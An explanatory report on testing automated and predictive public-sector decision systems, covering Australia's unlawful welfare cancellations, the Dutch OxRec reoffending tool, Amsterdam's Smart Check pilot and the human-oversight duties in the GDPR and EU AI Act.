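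The problem began during drafting, when DEWR planned no new procedures because it believed the amendment would bring the law into line with existing practice. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on the subject was "critically important". Four days later, after a discussion, DEWR wrote that the agencies had identified no effects on Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

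Both agencies had quality checks but assumed that the automated step was lawful. DEWR tested its software before each release to see whether it followed the business rules. Nobody had updated those rules to match the new law, so the software could pass without following it. DEWR also reviewed job seekers' compliance histories and trained decision-makers, but this work mainly concerned the content of individual decisions, not whether the software followed the Act.

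Services Australia's checks came closer to testing whether its system followed the law. Its quality checks covered whether legislation supported its decisions, and a separate team investigated cases of serious harm to customers. But the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so its checkers had no reason to treat an ordinary cancellation as an error. Its agreement with DEWR required only case studies, and only when DEWR asked for them. A single test case written from the amended section would have revealed the error, which more checks of the same kind would probably have missed.

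Under the Ombudsman's guidance, agencies should begin testing with the legislation, test again whenever they modify a system, and monitor its decisions throughout its life. Starting with the legislation would have helped here. But an agency that retested only after modifying its software would not have retested in April 2022, because the fault was that nobody had modified it. Agencies also have to test when the law changes, even if officials expect the change to have no practical effect. A test may be especially useful then, because it can check that expectation.

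The same 2022 Act required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework with safeguards for job seekers using online services. More than three years later, the department had not established the framework, though it said it already had many of the protections in place. The Ombudsman thought that developing those safeguards better could have reduced the risk of the error. DEWR says it consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

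### What the Deloitte review could not assure

DEWR commissioned Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the whole framework. The review team read legislation, policies and program documents, interviewed staff, mapped the processes and analysed the code. It also compared the framework with similar government programs and assessed how the department supervised it.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) describes a system with more than 370 business rules, which the department's documents did not consistently connect to legislation or policy. The documents also mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that existed only to keep the software working. Staff therefore had to use the software and its records to reconstruct how the system had decided a particular case. This makes it hard for a court or an ombudsman to check a decision, and for the person affected to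 understand it.

The department had described three incidents, affecting at least 1,326 people, as IT defects. Deloitte found that in two of them the code worked as its designers intended, but the designers had translated the policy wrongly in 2018. Deloitte said this made it more confident in the system's technical stability but less confident in the rules the system was applying. Testing the system against its design would have increased confidence in its stability without revealing that the design misstated the policy.

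The two reports differ on when the department found out about the earliest faults. According to Deloitte, they went undetected for more than five years, until July 2023. According to the Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified one of them in April 2020. If the timeline is right, the department knew about that fault for more than three years before it released a repair, and better testing would not have prevented that delay.

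Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the decisions the IT system produced, the policies and business rules behind them, or the department's arrangements for supervising the framework. This does not mean that every decision was wrong. Deloitte did not assess the legality of individual decisions, which was outside the scope of its review, and it gave no legal advice. The Ombudsman, not Deloitte, found that the cancellations were unlawful. Although Deloitte's report is titled *Statement of Assurance*, the work was advisory, and Deloitte did not conduct it or express a formal opinion under Australia's auditing and assurance standards.

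The department published the review in August 2025. On 26 September, Deloitte issued new versions of both documents, correcting citations and reference entries in each and amending the final report's summary of the Amato case. Press reports linked the errors to Deloitte's use of generative AI. In its notes on the update, Deloitte lists the corrections without giving a cause and maintains that the changes do not affect its findings or recommendations.

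The review criticises a department because its rules don't trace back to the law, so it is embarrassing that the review itself contains references that don't lead to their sources. These references are a good reason to distrust its account of case law and scholarship until someone has checked it. They matter less for its main finding about the system, which other evidence supports. The Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion from documents and answers the agencies supplied, and DEWR acknowledged in its reply to him that it had not sufficiently translated the legislation into decision-making and the IT system.

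### When the law leaves the decision to an official

A decision to cancel a payment under the amended Australian provision has no single correct answer, unlike the amount of a benefit, which an official can calculate. The provision does not list what an official should consider, so two careful officials could read the same file, reach opposite decisions, and both act lawfully.

DEWR faced this problem when it decided whom to compensate. It chose to pay only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully, reasoning that the compensation scheme requires evidence of actual loss in each case. Staff reviewed the records of all 985 cancellations. They repaid people when the original decision had not considered all the relevant information on file. They gave others the chance to supply more information, for example about illness, transport, housing or family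 violence. By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds of the 964 people.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair. The agencies had cancelled these people's payments unlawfully, even if a lawful decision might have gone against some of them. The approach also left people to find evidence about events up to three years old because of the agencies' mistake.

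The disagreement leads to two very different error rates. If "correct" means that an official made the decision the law required, all 985 cancellations were wrong. If it means that a lawful decision would have had the same result, some were right, but nobody knows exactly how many. The two-thirds figure can't be used to work out the number, because staff awarded compensation for overlooked information without having to show that it would have changed the result.

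The Ombudsman's standard is better for a conformity test. A tester can establish whether the software waited for a decision, whether the official could choose either result, and whether the recorded reasons address the person's circumstances, but not what an official would have decided in a conversation that never took place. The likely result still matters for compensation, because it affects how much a person lost.

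An office can test decisions to a limited extent. Suppose it gives 40 old case files to five experienced officials, who each decide every case without seeing the others' answers. All five agree on 28 cases and split on 12. The 28 can serve as a reference standard if a lawyer checks the reasons, since five people trained from the same faulty manual may all make the same mistake. On the other 12, an answer that differs from the majority's is not necessarily an error. But if officials keep splitting over cases that look alike, the office may need clearer guidance, because claimants' payments depend on who opens the file.

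Replacing the official with fixed criteria would make the system easier to test, but not necessarily lawful. Software might apply a rule such as "cancel unless the person is homeless" perfectly without allowing for someone who missed the morning appointment and came in the afternoon. The Ombudsman's guidance notes that Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating one.

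DEWR has decided to bring officials back into the process. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Duggan, said the persistent-failure penalties would stay paused until safeguards for human decision-making are in place. Duggan expects them to resume in early 2027. Two other parts of the framework, including cancellations for failing to reconnect, restarted on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR.

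If the screen gives officials a real choice when the paused penalties return, it would pass the third case in the table. If officials then chose cancellation in each of the next several hundred decisions, the department would have good reason to read the files, although the pattern alone would not prove that officials had ignored anyone's circumstances.

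## Testing whether predictions are right for the people they are used on

A tester validates a predictive system by comparing its scores with what later happened, using recent data on people like those the institution will score. The tester judges the results by the scores' intended purpose.

### Four questions about a prediction

A model can be good at predicting the wrong thing. Suppose the invented benefits office wants to find fraud and trains a model on past claims that investigators marked "overpaid". If most overpayments were honest mistakes, the model learns to find people who struggle with forms. No single statistic measures this problem, but the office can have an investigator read 100 of the files marked "overpaid" and count the frauds. If 15 are fraud, even a model that found every overpayment would mostly be flagging honest people. Models of reoffending have a similar problem.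 Researchers usually know only about offences that reach official records, so the models partly predict who gets caught.

If the target is right, the scores should also put people in the right order. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. For example, if two people who reoffended had scores of 60 and 30, and three who did not had scores of 50, 20 and 10, there are six pairs with one person from each group. The 60 is higher than all three of the others and the 30 is higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, uses a scale on which 0.6 to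 0.7 is limited and 0.7 to 0.8 is reasonable.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed rates. If a model gives each of 100 people a 20 per cent risk of reoffending, about 20 of them should reoffend. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score, for example, keeps everyone in the same order and so leaves the AUC unchanged, but it makes accurate probabilities wrong. An office that investigates the 500 highest-scoring claims mainly needs the order to be right, but a judge who reads that a defendant has a 36 per cent risk also needs the number to be right.

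A model's predictions can be right overall but wrong for particular groups. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 30 per cent risk of reoffending, and 300 of them reoffend. If 100 of the 500 people with stable housing reoffended, and 200 of the 500 without it, the actual rates were 20 and 40 per cent, so the model overstated the risk for the first group and understated it for the second. The tester therefore has to repeat the measurements for each group that matters, and again when the model is used in a new place or the data get old.

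Sometimes a model cannot treat groups equally by every measure. In the example below, 60 per cent of people with a high score and 20 per cent of people with a low score reoffend in each group, so the scores are equally well calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% score | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| People with a 20% score | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
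| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of those, people with a 60% score | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to get the high score as those in group B. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect model can be calibrated for both and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each. An institution has to decide which kind of equality it wants before the test, because afterwards it could report whichever one its model achieved.

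### A hospital model that did worse elsewhere

The standard example of a model that performed worse than expected in a new place is a sepsis predictor from Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model was meant to warn staff of it early. Wong and colleagues (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

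Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the medical news outlet STAT. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, showed that the model's measured accuracy also depended on when its predictions were made. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53 per cent of the time when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from data recorded after doctors had begun to suspect an infection, when a warning was less useful.

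### The Dutch reoffending tool

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people, for instance on whether treatment or a ban on visiting certain places would make another offence less likely. In 2018 its three organisations began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in every case they advised on. In 2023 and 2024, staff filled it in about 43,500 times a year.

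OxRec uses the answers to 13 questions on topics such as age, previous violence, income and drug use. Each answer has a weight, and a formula turns the total into a probability that the person will reoffend within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a two-year risk below 30 per cent counts as low and one of 50 per cent or more as high. For violent offences, the limits are 10 and 30 per cent.

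Researchers at the University of Oxford had calculated the weights from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before adopting the tool, the Dutch service asked the developers to validate it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, or from reasonable to limited on the Inspectorate's scale. The tool also greatly overstated the risk, so the developers multiplied everyone's prediction by the same factor to bring the average down to the observed rate. This left everyone in the same order, so it could not improve the ranking.

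The Inspectorate lists several reasons why a tool built on Swedish prisoners might work poorly for the Dutch service. The service also used it on suspects and on convicted people who had not gone to prison. People in the Dutch sample used more drugs and had committed more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, yet they reoffended less. The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 questions differently. In the original, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after one's children, although the weight for that question came from data on paid work.

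Seena Fazel, one of the developers, rejects part of this criticism. He told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the tool does not rely on older Swedish data, because his team revised it for Dutch use and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. The team did use Dutch data to adjust the overall level of risk. But according to the Inspectorate, nobody recalculated the weights, so the importance of drug use relative to age, for example, was still based on Swedish data.

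The Dutch version also left out two of the original questions. The service dropped the one about migration background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity. The software instead gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. The other omitted question was about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The validation had no Dutch data on this, so the calculation assumed that nobody had such an illness. This assumption may have little effect on the average score for a whole population, but it lowers the score of everyone who is severely mentally ill.

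On top of all this, the service's own software contained three errors, which the Inspectorate traced back to the launch in 2018:

1. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high.
2. The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners.
3. The weight for drug problems in the calculation of general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made those people's risk too low.

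The first two errors cancelled each other out for short-term prisoners. The software put them in the wrong category, but because of the swap, that category had the right formula for them. A tester who tried only a short-term prisoner would have seen no problem with the formula. If programmers then repaired only the swap, these prisoners would start getting the wrong formula.

### What the 21 per cent measures

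To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate created more than 2.9 million imaginary people, one for every possible combination of answers. It calculated each person's risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service had done it, with the software errors and the two questions missing.

| Risk category given by the service's version | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
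| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For offences of any kind, the service's version understated the risk in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overstated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points.

Two accounts report the 21 per cent figure less precisely. The Inspectorate's press release, reposted in English as Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says the risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of the recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) says the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time. The simulation did not measure how often the tool was wrong about real people, though both accounts sound as if it did.

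The simulation compared the service's scores with the intended scores, so it was a conformity test. "Too low" means lower than the developers' formula would have given, and that formula had an AUC of only 0.68 in the Dutch validation. The simulation did not use data on whether people actually reoffended, so it can't show how well the faulty version predicted reoffending.

The imaginary people are also unlike the service's clients. A set containing every combination of answers gives each answer equal weight, however rare it is. If severe mental illness was a yes-or-no question in the simulation, half of the imaginary people had it. Fazel puts the share at no more than 3 per cent in comparable groups. The share of clients given the wrong category could therefore be well below 21 per cent, or above it if the errors affected common combinations more.

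Fazel's team ran its own simulation of 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 per cent. This is a useful correction, but the average can be small even when many individual scores change a lot, especially if increases and decreases cancel out. Researchers still need to put the answers that staff entered for real people through the corrected formula and count how many people change category, which neither simulation can replace.

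That check would still not show what happened in court. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the State Secretary told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether staff would have given different advice, because the advice rested on human judgment. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Coenradie asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably been punished too harshly because of the scores, and the State Secretary's successor, Van Bruggen, answered no. Since nobody can establish whether the advice would have been different, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody was punished too harshly.

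### Which test would have found each fault

Most of these faults would have shown up in fairly simple tests.

| Fault | Test that would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Calculate one long-term prisoner's and one non-prisoner's risk by hand from the published formula |
| Short-term prisoners misclassified | Check which category the software assigns, as well as the final score |
| Wrong weight for drug problems | Compare two people who differ only in drug use with the published result |
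| Severe mental illness left out | Check calibration among people who have such an illness |
| Fixed share of the migrant weight | Check calibration separately by migration background |
| Old data from Swedish prisoners | Measure ranking and calibration on recent Dutch cases, separately for suspects, prisoners and others |
| Changed definitions | Score the same people under both definitions and compare |
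| Neighbourhood and income | Compare accuracy with and without them, and errors between ethnic groups |

The first three are conformity tests, and anyone with the published formula could have done them in an afternoon. Validation would have given the service a second chance to notice the swap, but the service had no plan to validate periodically. By the end of 2020, it could have looked up whether the people it scored in 2018 had reoffended within two years. If it had checked prisoners and non-prisoners separately, it might have found that prisoners reoffended more often than predicted and the others less often. A check on everyone together could have missed this, because the two errors could cancel out.

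The service also used three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no faults in how the software calculated their scores, but STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 had no known validation in the Netherlands. STATIC-99R had been validated there on data from 1995 to 2002, with an AUC of 0.74, but the study didn't check calibration. The service could therefore show that it was adding up the points correctly, but not what a given total meant for a Dutch offender today. The risk labels were also hard to compare, because "high" starts at a predicted risk of 19.6 per cent in STATIC-99R and at 30 or 50 per cent in OxRec.

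The last row of the table concerns a warning the service had received years earlier. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued that a score for someone's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity, since some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status. That does not answer van Dijck's argument, because a variable can reflect both socio-economic status and ethnicity.

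The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, such as proof that they substantially improve the predictions and that there is no reasonable alternative. The service had never compared OxRec with a version that left out these variables. It had defended the neighbourhood score on the grounds that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, but the Inspectorate argued that a variable with so little effect probably doesn't improve the tool much either.

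However, Van Bruggen confirmed to parliament that both variables are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The Inspectorate considered the current use of the variables prohibited because the service had not met the conditions. It did not measure whether people with a migration background received worse scores than they should have, which the service is now investigating.

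### What staff learned about their own judgment

The service responds to much of the criticism by saying that OxRec never made decisions. It says staff first investigate a person's circumstances and then compare their own view with the score, which serves as a "mirror". The service's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, also describes the tool as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it.

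The Inspectorate found a different message in an internal training podcast, which told staff to use both the tool and their own judgment but added that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that when the tool gives a low risk and the staff member thinks it is medium, they could adjust their judgment accordingly if the percentage is only one or two points below medium. In the Inspectorate's simulation, the software's average error for general reoffending was larger than those one or two points, though for violent reoffending it was only about one point.

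The service could have tested the coin claim. Staff would have had to record their own estimates for a few hundred people before seeing the scores, and two years later the service would have calculated the AUC of both the estimates and the scores. A staff AUC near 0.5 would have supported the claim. Staff also had reason to be sceptical of the tool. Its AUC of 0.68 means that when a person who reoffended was paired with one who did not, the tool failed to give the higher score to the person who reoffended about a third of the time.

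The final judgment matched the tool's category in 78 per cent of cases. This does not prove that staff deferred to the tool, because two good assessments of the same person should often agree. It also does not support the tool's accuracy, because the software displayed the score immediately before staff entered their judgment. The Inspectorate interviewed five staff members. Some said the score counted as much as their own assessment, or was sometimes decisive in doubtful cases, while others felt free to depart from it.

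The service repaired the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Staff now rely on structured judgment and checks by colleagues. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the service intends to bring the tool back after a full check of the software and the other improvements. A new Dutch validation is under way, according to the register entry.

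### Why some unflagged cases need checking

For most of the people assessed with OxRec, its users could later find out whether the person had reoffended. But many institutions learn the outcome only for the cases their system selects, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A fraud team investigates the claims that a model flags and pays the rest, so it doesn't learn which of the paid claims were fraudulent. A bank sees whether accepted applicants repay, but never learns whether the people it rejected would have.

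Suppose a fraud tool scores 10,000 claims and flags 500. Investigators check all 500 and confirm that 150 are wrong. The office now knows that 30 per cent of flags were justified, and may be pleased if random checks used to find far fewer. But it doesn't know what share of all the wrong claims it caught. Its records would look the same whether those 150 were the only wrong claims or another 1,350 got through, in which case it caught only a tenth.

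To find out, the office draws 400 claims at random from the 9,500 that the tool did not flag, and investigators check them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. They find 8 wrong, or 2 per cent. At that rate, the tool missed about 190 wrong claims. It caught 150, or 44 per cent of the estimated total of 340.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight wrong claims. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 80 to 370 for the number of missed claims and about 29 to 65 per cent for the share caught. If the office checked 1,600 claims and found 32 wrong, the range for the share caught would narrow to roughly 36 to 54 per cent. Either result is more informative than the 30 per cent figure, which doesn't measure missed claims.

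The random sample is also useful for retraining the model, because random checks are the only ones whose selection doesn't depend on what somebody already suspected. If the office retrains the tool only on claims the tool flagged, it gets better at finding the kinds of error it already finds. Suppose it flags many self-employed people and almost nobody with an undeclared partner. Investigators will then confirm errors among the self-employed, and the new version will learn to flag more self-employed people while still missing those with undeclared partners.

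Sampling burdens claimants as well as the office. Of the 400 people in the sample, 392 go through a check although their claims are correct. The office can reduce the harm by using records it already holds and by continuing to pay people during the check, unlike HM Revenue & Customs in its first full Child Benefit rollout. It doesn't need to sample every month, but if it never samples, it should not claim to know how much fraud its tool detects.

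### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, on real applications before deciding whether to adopt it. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint investigation in 2025. The model was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation, a choice caseworkers normally made. Its developers used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from people staff had already chosen to investigate.

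The developers tested for bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, even though its inputs did not include nationality. The developers then changed how much each group counted in the training data, and the gap shrank in their tests.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 new applications and compared the model's choices with those of caseworkers. The bias came back in a different form, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check also selected more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, without being better at finding the applications that deserved it. The city ended the project. With 1,600 applications, and far fewer flags within each group, chance may explain some of the reversal. Still, the correction had worked on past cases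 and the city had no evidence that it worked on new ones, which was the point of running the pilot. (A comparison like this covers the model's choices. Whether caseworkers decide better with a model's help is a separate experiment.)

### When the past decisions were wrong

All these measures depend on knowing the right answer, but often the only answers on file are earlier decisions by staff, which is a serious problem for validation as many institutions practise it. If investigators at the benefits office used to overlook undeclared partners, they will have recorded those claims as correct. A model that copies the investigators' decisions will then match the files almost perfectly, while one that finds the partners will appear to raise false alarms.

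One remedy is blind double review, in which two experienced officers each decide the same 400 claims without seeing the model's score, the original decision or each other's answers. If they agree on 370, a third officer settles the other 30. This removes the influence of the score, which made the 78 per cent figure for OxRec unreliable. But high agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If each officer marked one claim in ten as wrong at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of claims.

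For harder cases, an office can convene a panel of people with different expertise, such as an investigator, a lawyer and someone who represents claimants. Members should write down their answers before discussing the case, since otherwise the most senior member may decide for everyone. A panel can correct a misreading of the law that a whole department shares, but it is expensive and has only the file to work from. If nobody asked the claimant about a partner, the panel can't know the answer any better than the original investigator did.

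Later outcomes, where they exist, provide a check that doesn't depend on opinion. For example, records show whether someone was convicted again within two years. But such records arrive late. According to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), the Dutch research institute WODC measures reoffending every two years, and the latest measurement, which the government sent to parliament in September 2026, covers 2012 to 2022. A service that relied on it alone would be evaluating today's tool with data on people from at least four years ago.

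The decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 people a 50 per cent risk of reoffending, the court orders treatment because of it, and 35 reoffend. The treatment may have kept 15 people from reoffending, but the tool will appear to have overstated the risk. Recalibrating it to 35 per cent would make the next group look less in need of treatment. To avoid that mistake, the tester has to record who received treatment and compare them with similar people who didn't. Even then, the two groups may differ in ways the file doesn't record, because courts rarely assign treatment at random.

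## What the law asks of human oversight

Conformity tests and validation show how often a system is wrong. Many laws also call for an institution to assign someone to catch the mistakes, but they differ in what the institution would have to prove about that person.

Suppose an inspector asks the invented benefits office to show that it oversees its payment system. A duty of presence only requires a person in the process, so a staff rota and the reviewer's signature on each decision would be enough. A duty of ability means the inspector must check whether the reviewer understands the rules, sees all three months of earnings, has enough time for each case, and can change a payment without fear of her manager. A duty of effect requires the office to show that claimants suffer fewer or smaller errors than they would without her.

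Most of the laws below require that people be able to oversee the system. Some mention effective oversight as an aim, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

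Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a bank can't avoid it by paying a clerk to click "approve", according to guidelines the EU's data protection regulators revised in February 2018. Human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If a reviewer routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A bank without a capable reviewer therefore has to meet the article's conditions, though the article doesn't require it to employ one.

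The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Had the court accepted this, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have said its staff made it. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a Dutch Senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the ruling means that Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on the computed probability, even if a human takes the final decision.

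It can be hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or assessing each file properly and finding the applicants to be poor risks. To find out, the bank could give the officers 200 of the files without the scores. If they accept 60, or 30 per cent, but accept only 1 per cent when they can see the score, the score determines the outcome in most of those cases.

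In advice from October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority applied the judgment to public bodies that use software to choose whom to check (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It concluded that an agency may do this without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The agency must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The government told the lower house that the selection may lead only to steps such as asking questions or collecting information, and that any consequences must come after a person has handled the case (Tweede Kamer, 2025). HM Revenue & Customs' first full Child Benefit rollout would probably have failed the second condition, because it suspended payments at the start of each enquiry and checked payroll records later.

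The authority has also written guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful. It consulted on a draft until April 2025 and received replies from government bodies, companies, foundations and academics, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Its press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final version that July.

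The draft went further than the 2018 guidelines by suggesting ways to check the reviewers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) quotes its suggestion that organisations monitor how often a reviewer rejects the algorithm's result, as "a starting point for further investigation". The draft also recommended introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. It warned organisations not to shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. If the benefits office gives its reviewer 90 seconds per case and she misses errors, the office has to change the process.

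### The AI Act, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively", and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to do so. The Act comes closest to requiring that oversight actually work in Article 14(2), under which oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

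These duties do not apply yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) sets out the current timetable. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

An employer might, for example, use software to rank job applications and have a recruiter oversee it. The software cannot read scanned CVs and gives them all low scores. The table shows the evidence that the employer or the software's provider could produce for each duty, both from documents and from a test.

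| Provision | Duty | Evidence on paper | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Enable her to understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Training record, list of known limits | She notices that the scanned CVs have unusually low scores |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable her to remain aware of automation bias | Slides from a briefing | A quiz can show that she knows about the bias, but not that she resists it |
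| 14(4)(c) | Enable her to interpret the output correctly | Guide to the scores | She explains what a score of 70 means for several applicants |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable her to disregard, override or reverse the output | Override button, written authority | She rejects a wrong ranking and the applicant gets an interview |
| 14(4)(e) | Enable her to stop the system safely | A stop button | In a drill, she stops it and no half-processed application disappears |
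| 14(5) | Have two people separately verify a biometric identification | Two signatures | Neither sees the other's answer, and they reject known false matches |
| 26(2) | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support | Job descriptions, rota | Timed cases show whether she can check one properly in the time she has |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it creates a risk | Monitoring plan | Staff trace one real fault from its discovery to the suspension |
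| 26(6) | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Retention policy | Someone reconstructs an old decision from the logs |

The first five duties in the table fall on the provider, which must supply a system that makes them possible. The provider can build an override button, but the employer decides whether the recruiter has time to use it. An inspector could miss a workload of 400 applications a day by looking only at the product, or a screen that hides the reason for a low score by looking only at the employer.

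Article 14(5) applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both will confirm 20 per cent, the same as with one checker. Requiring two independent confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, together they will reject nearly 10 per cent.

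Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between two extremes, checklists and studies of overseers' performance. A checklist has items such as "there is a stop button". In a study, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Checklists cost little, but an organisation can complete one without knowing whether its oversight works. Studies directly measure whether oversight works, but they require expertise, may not carry over to another workplace, and may need repeating after updates or staff changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that small businesses may be unable to afford such work, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

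One of the paper's solutions is to start with a checklist and add a study if the results are not clear enough. This would save money, but it would miss organisations whose checklists look clear but whose oversight fails anyway, as happened in Poland's employment services. It would be safer to base the decision to run a study on how much harm an undetected error could do, and to test a few organisations with perfect checklists as well.

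### The duty to remain "aware" of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubted that this wording would achieve much.

As part of their objection, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a duty centred on providers doesn't deal adequately with the reasons people rely too much on software. Those reasons include the software's design and the conditions people work in. The provider controls the design, but the deployer controls things like workload, targets and how managers react to an override.

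They also think a regulator would struggle to prove that the recruiter was biased. If she rejects a good applicant whom the software ranked low, she may have deferred to the ranking, or she may have read the CV and made the same mistake herself. A single decision doesn't show which. It is even harder to prove that she was unaware of her bias. The regulator can check that the provider warned her, so in practice the duty may require only a warning.

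Finally, they question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias, rather than regulate the risk that people will over-rely on the system. A recruiter can know about the bias and still give in to it. Experiments can test how strong the bias is and whether warnings reduce it. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on the bias, so that the requirement can change as the evidence does.

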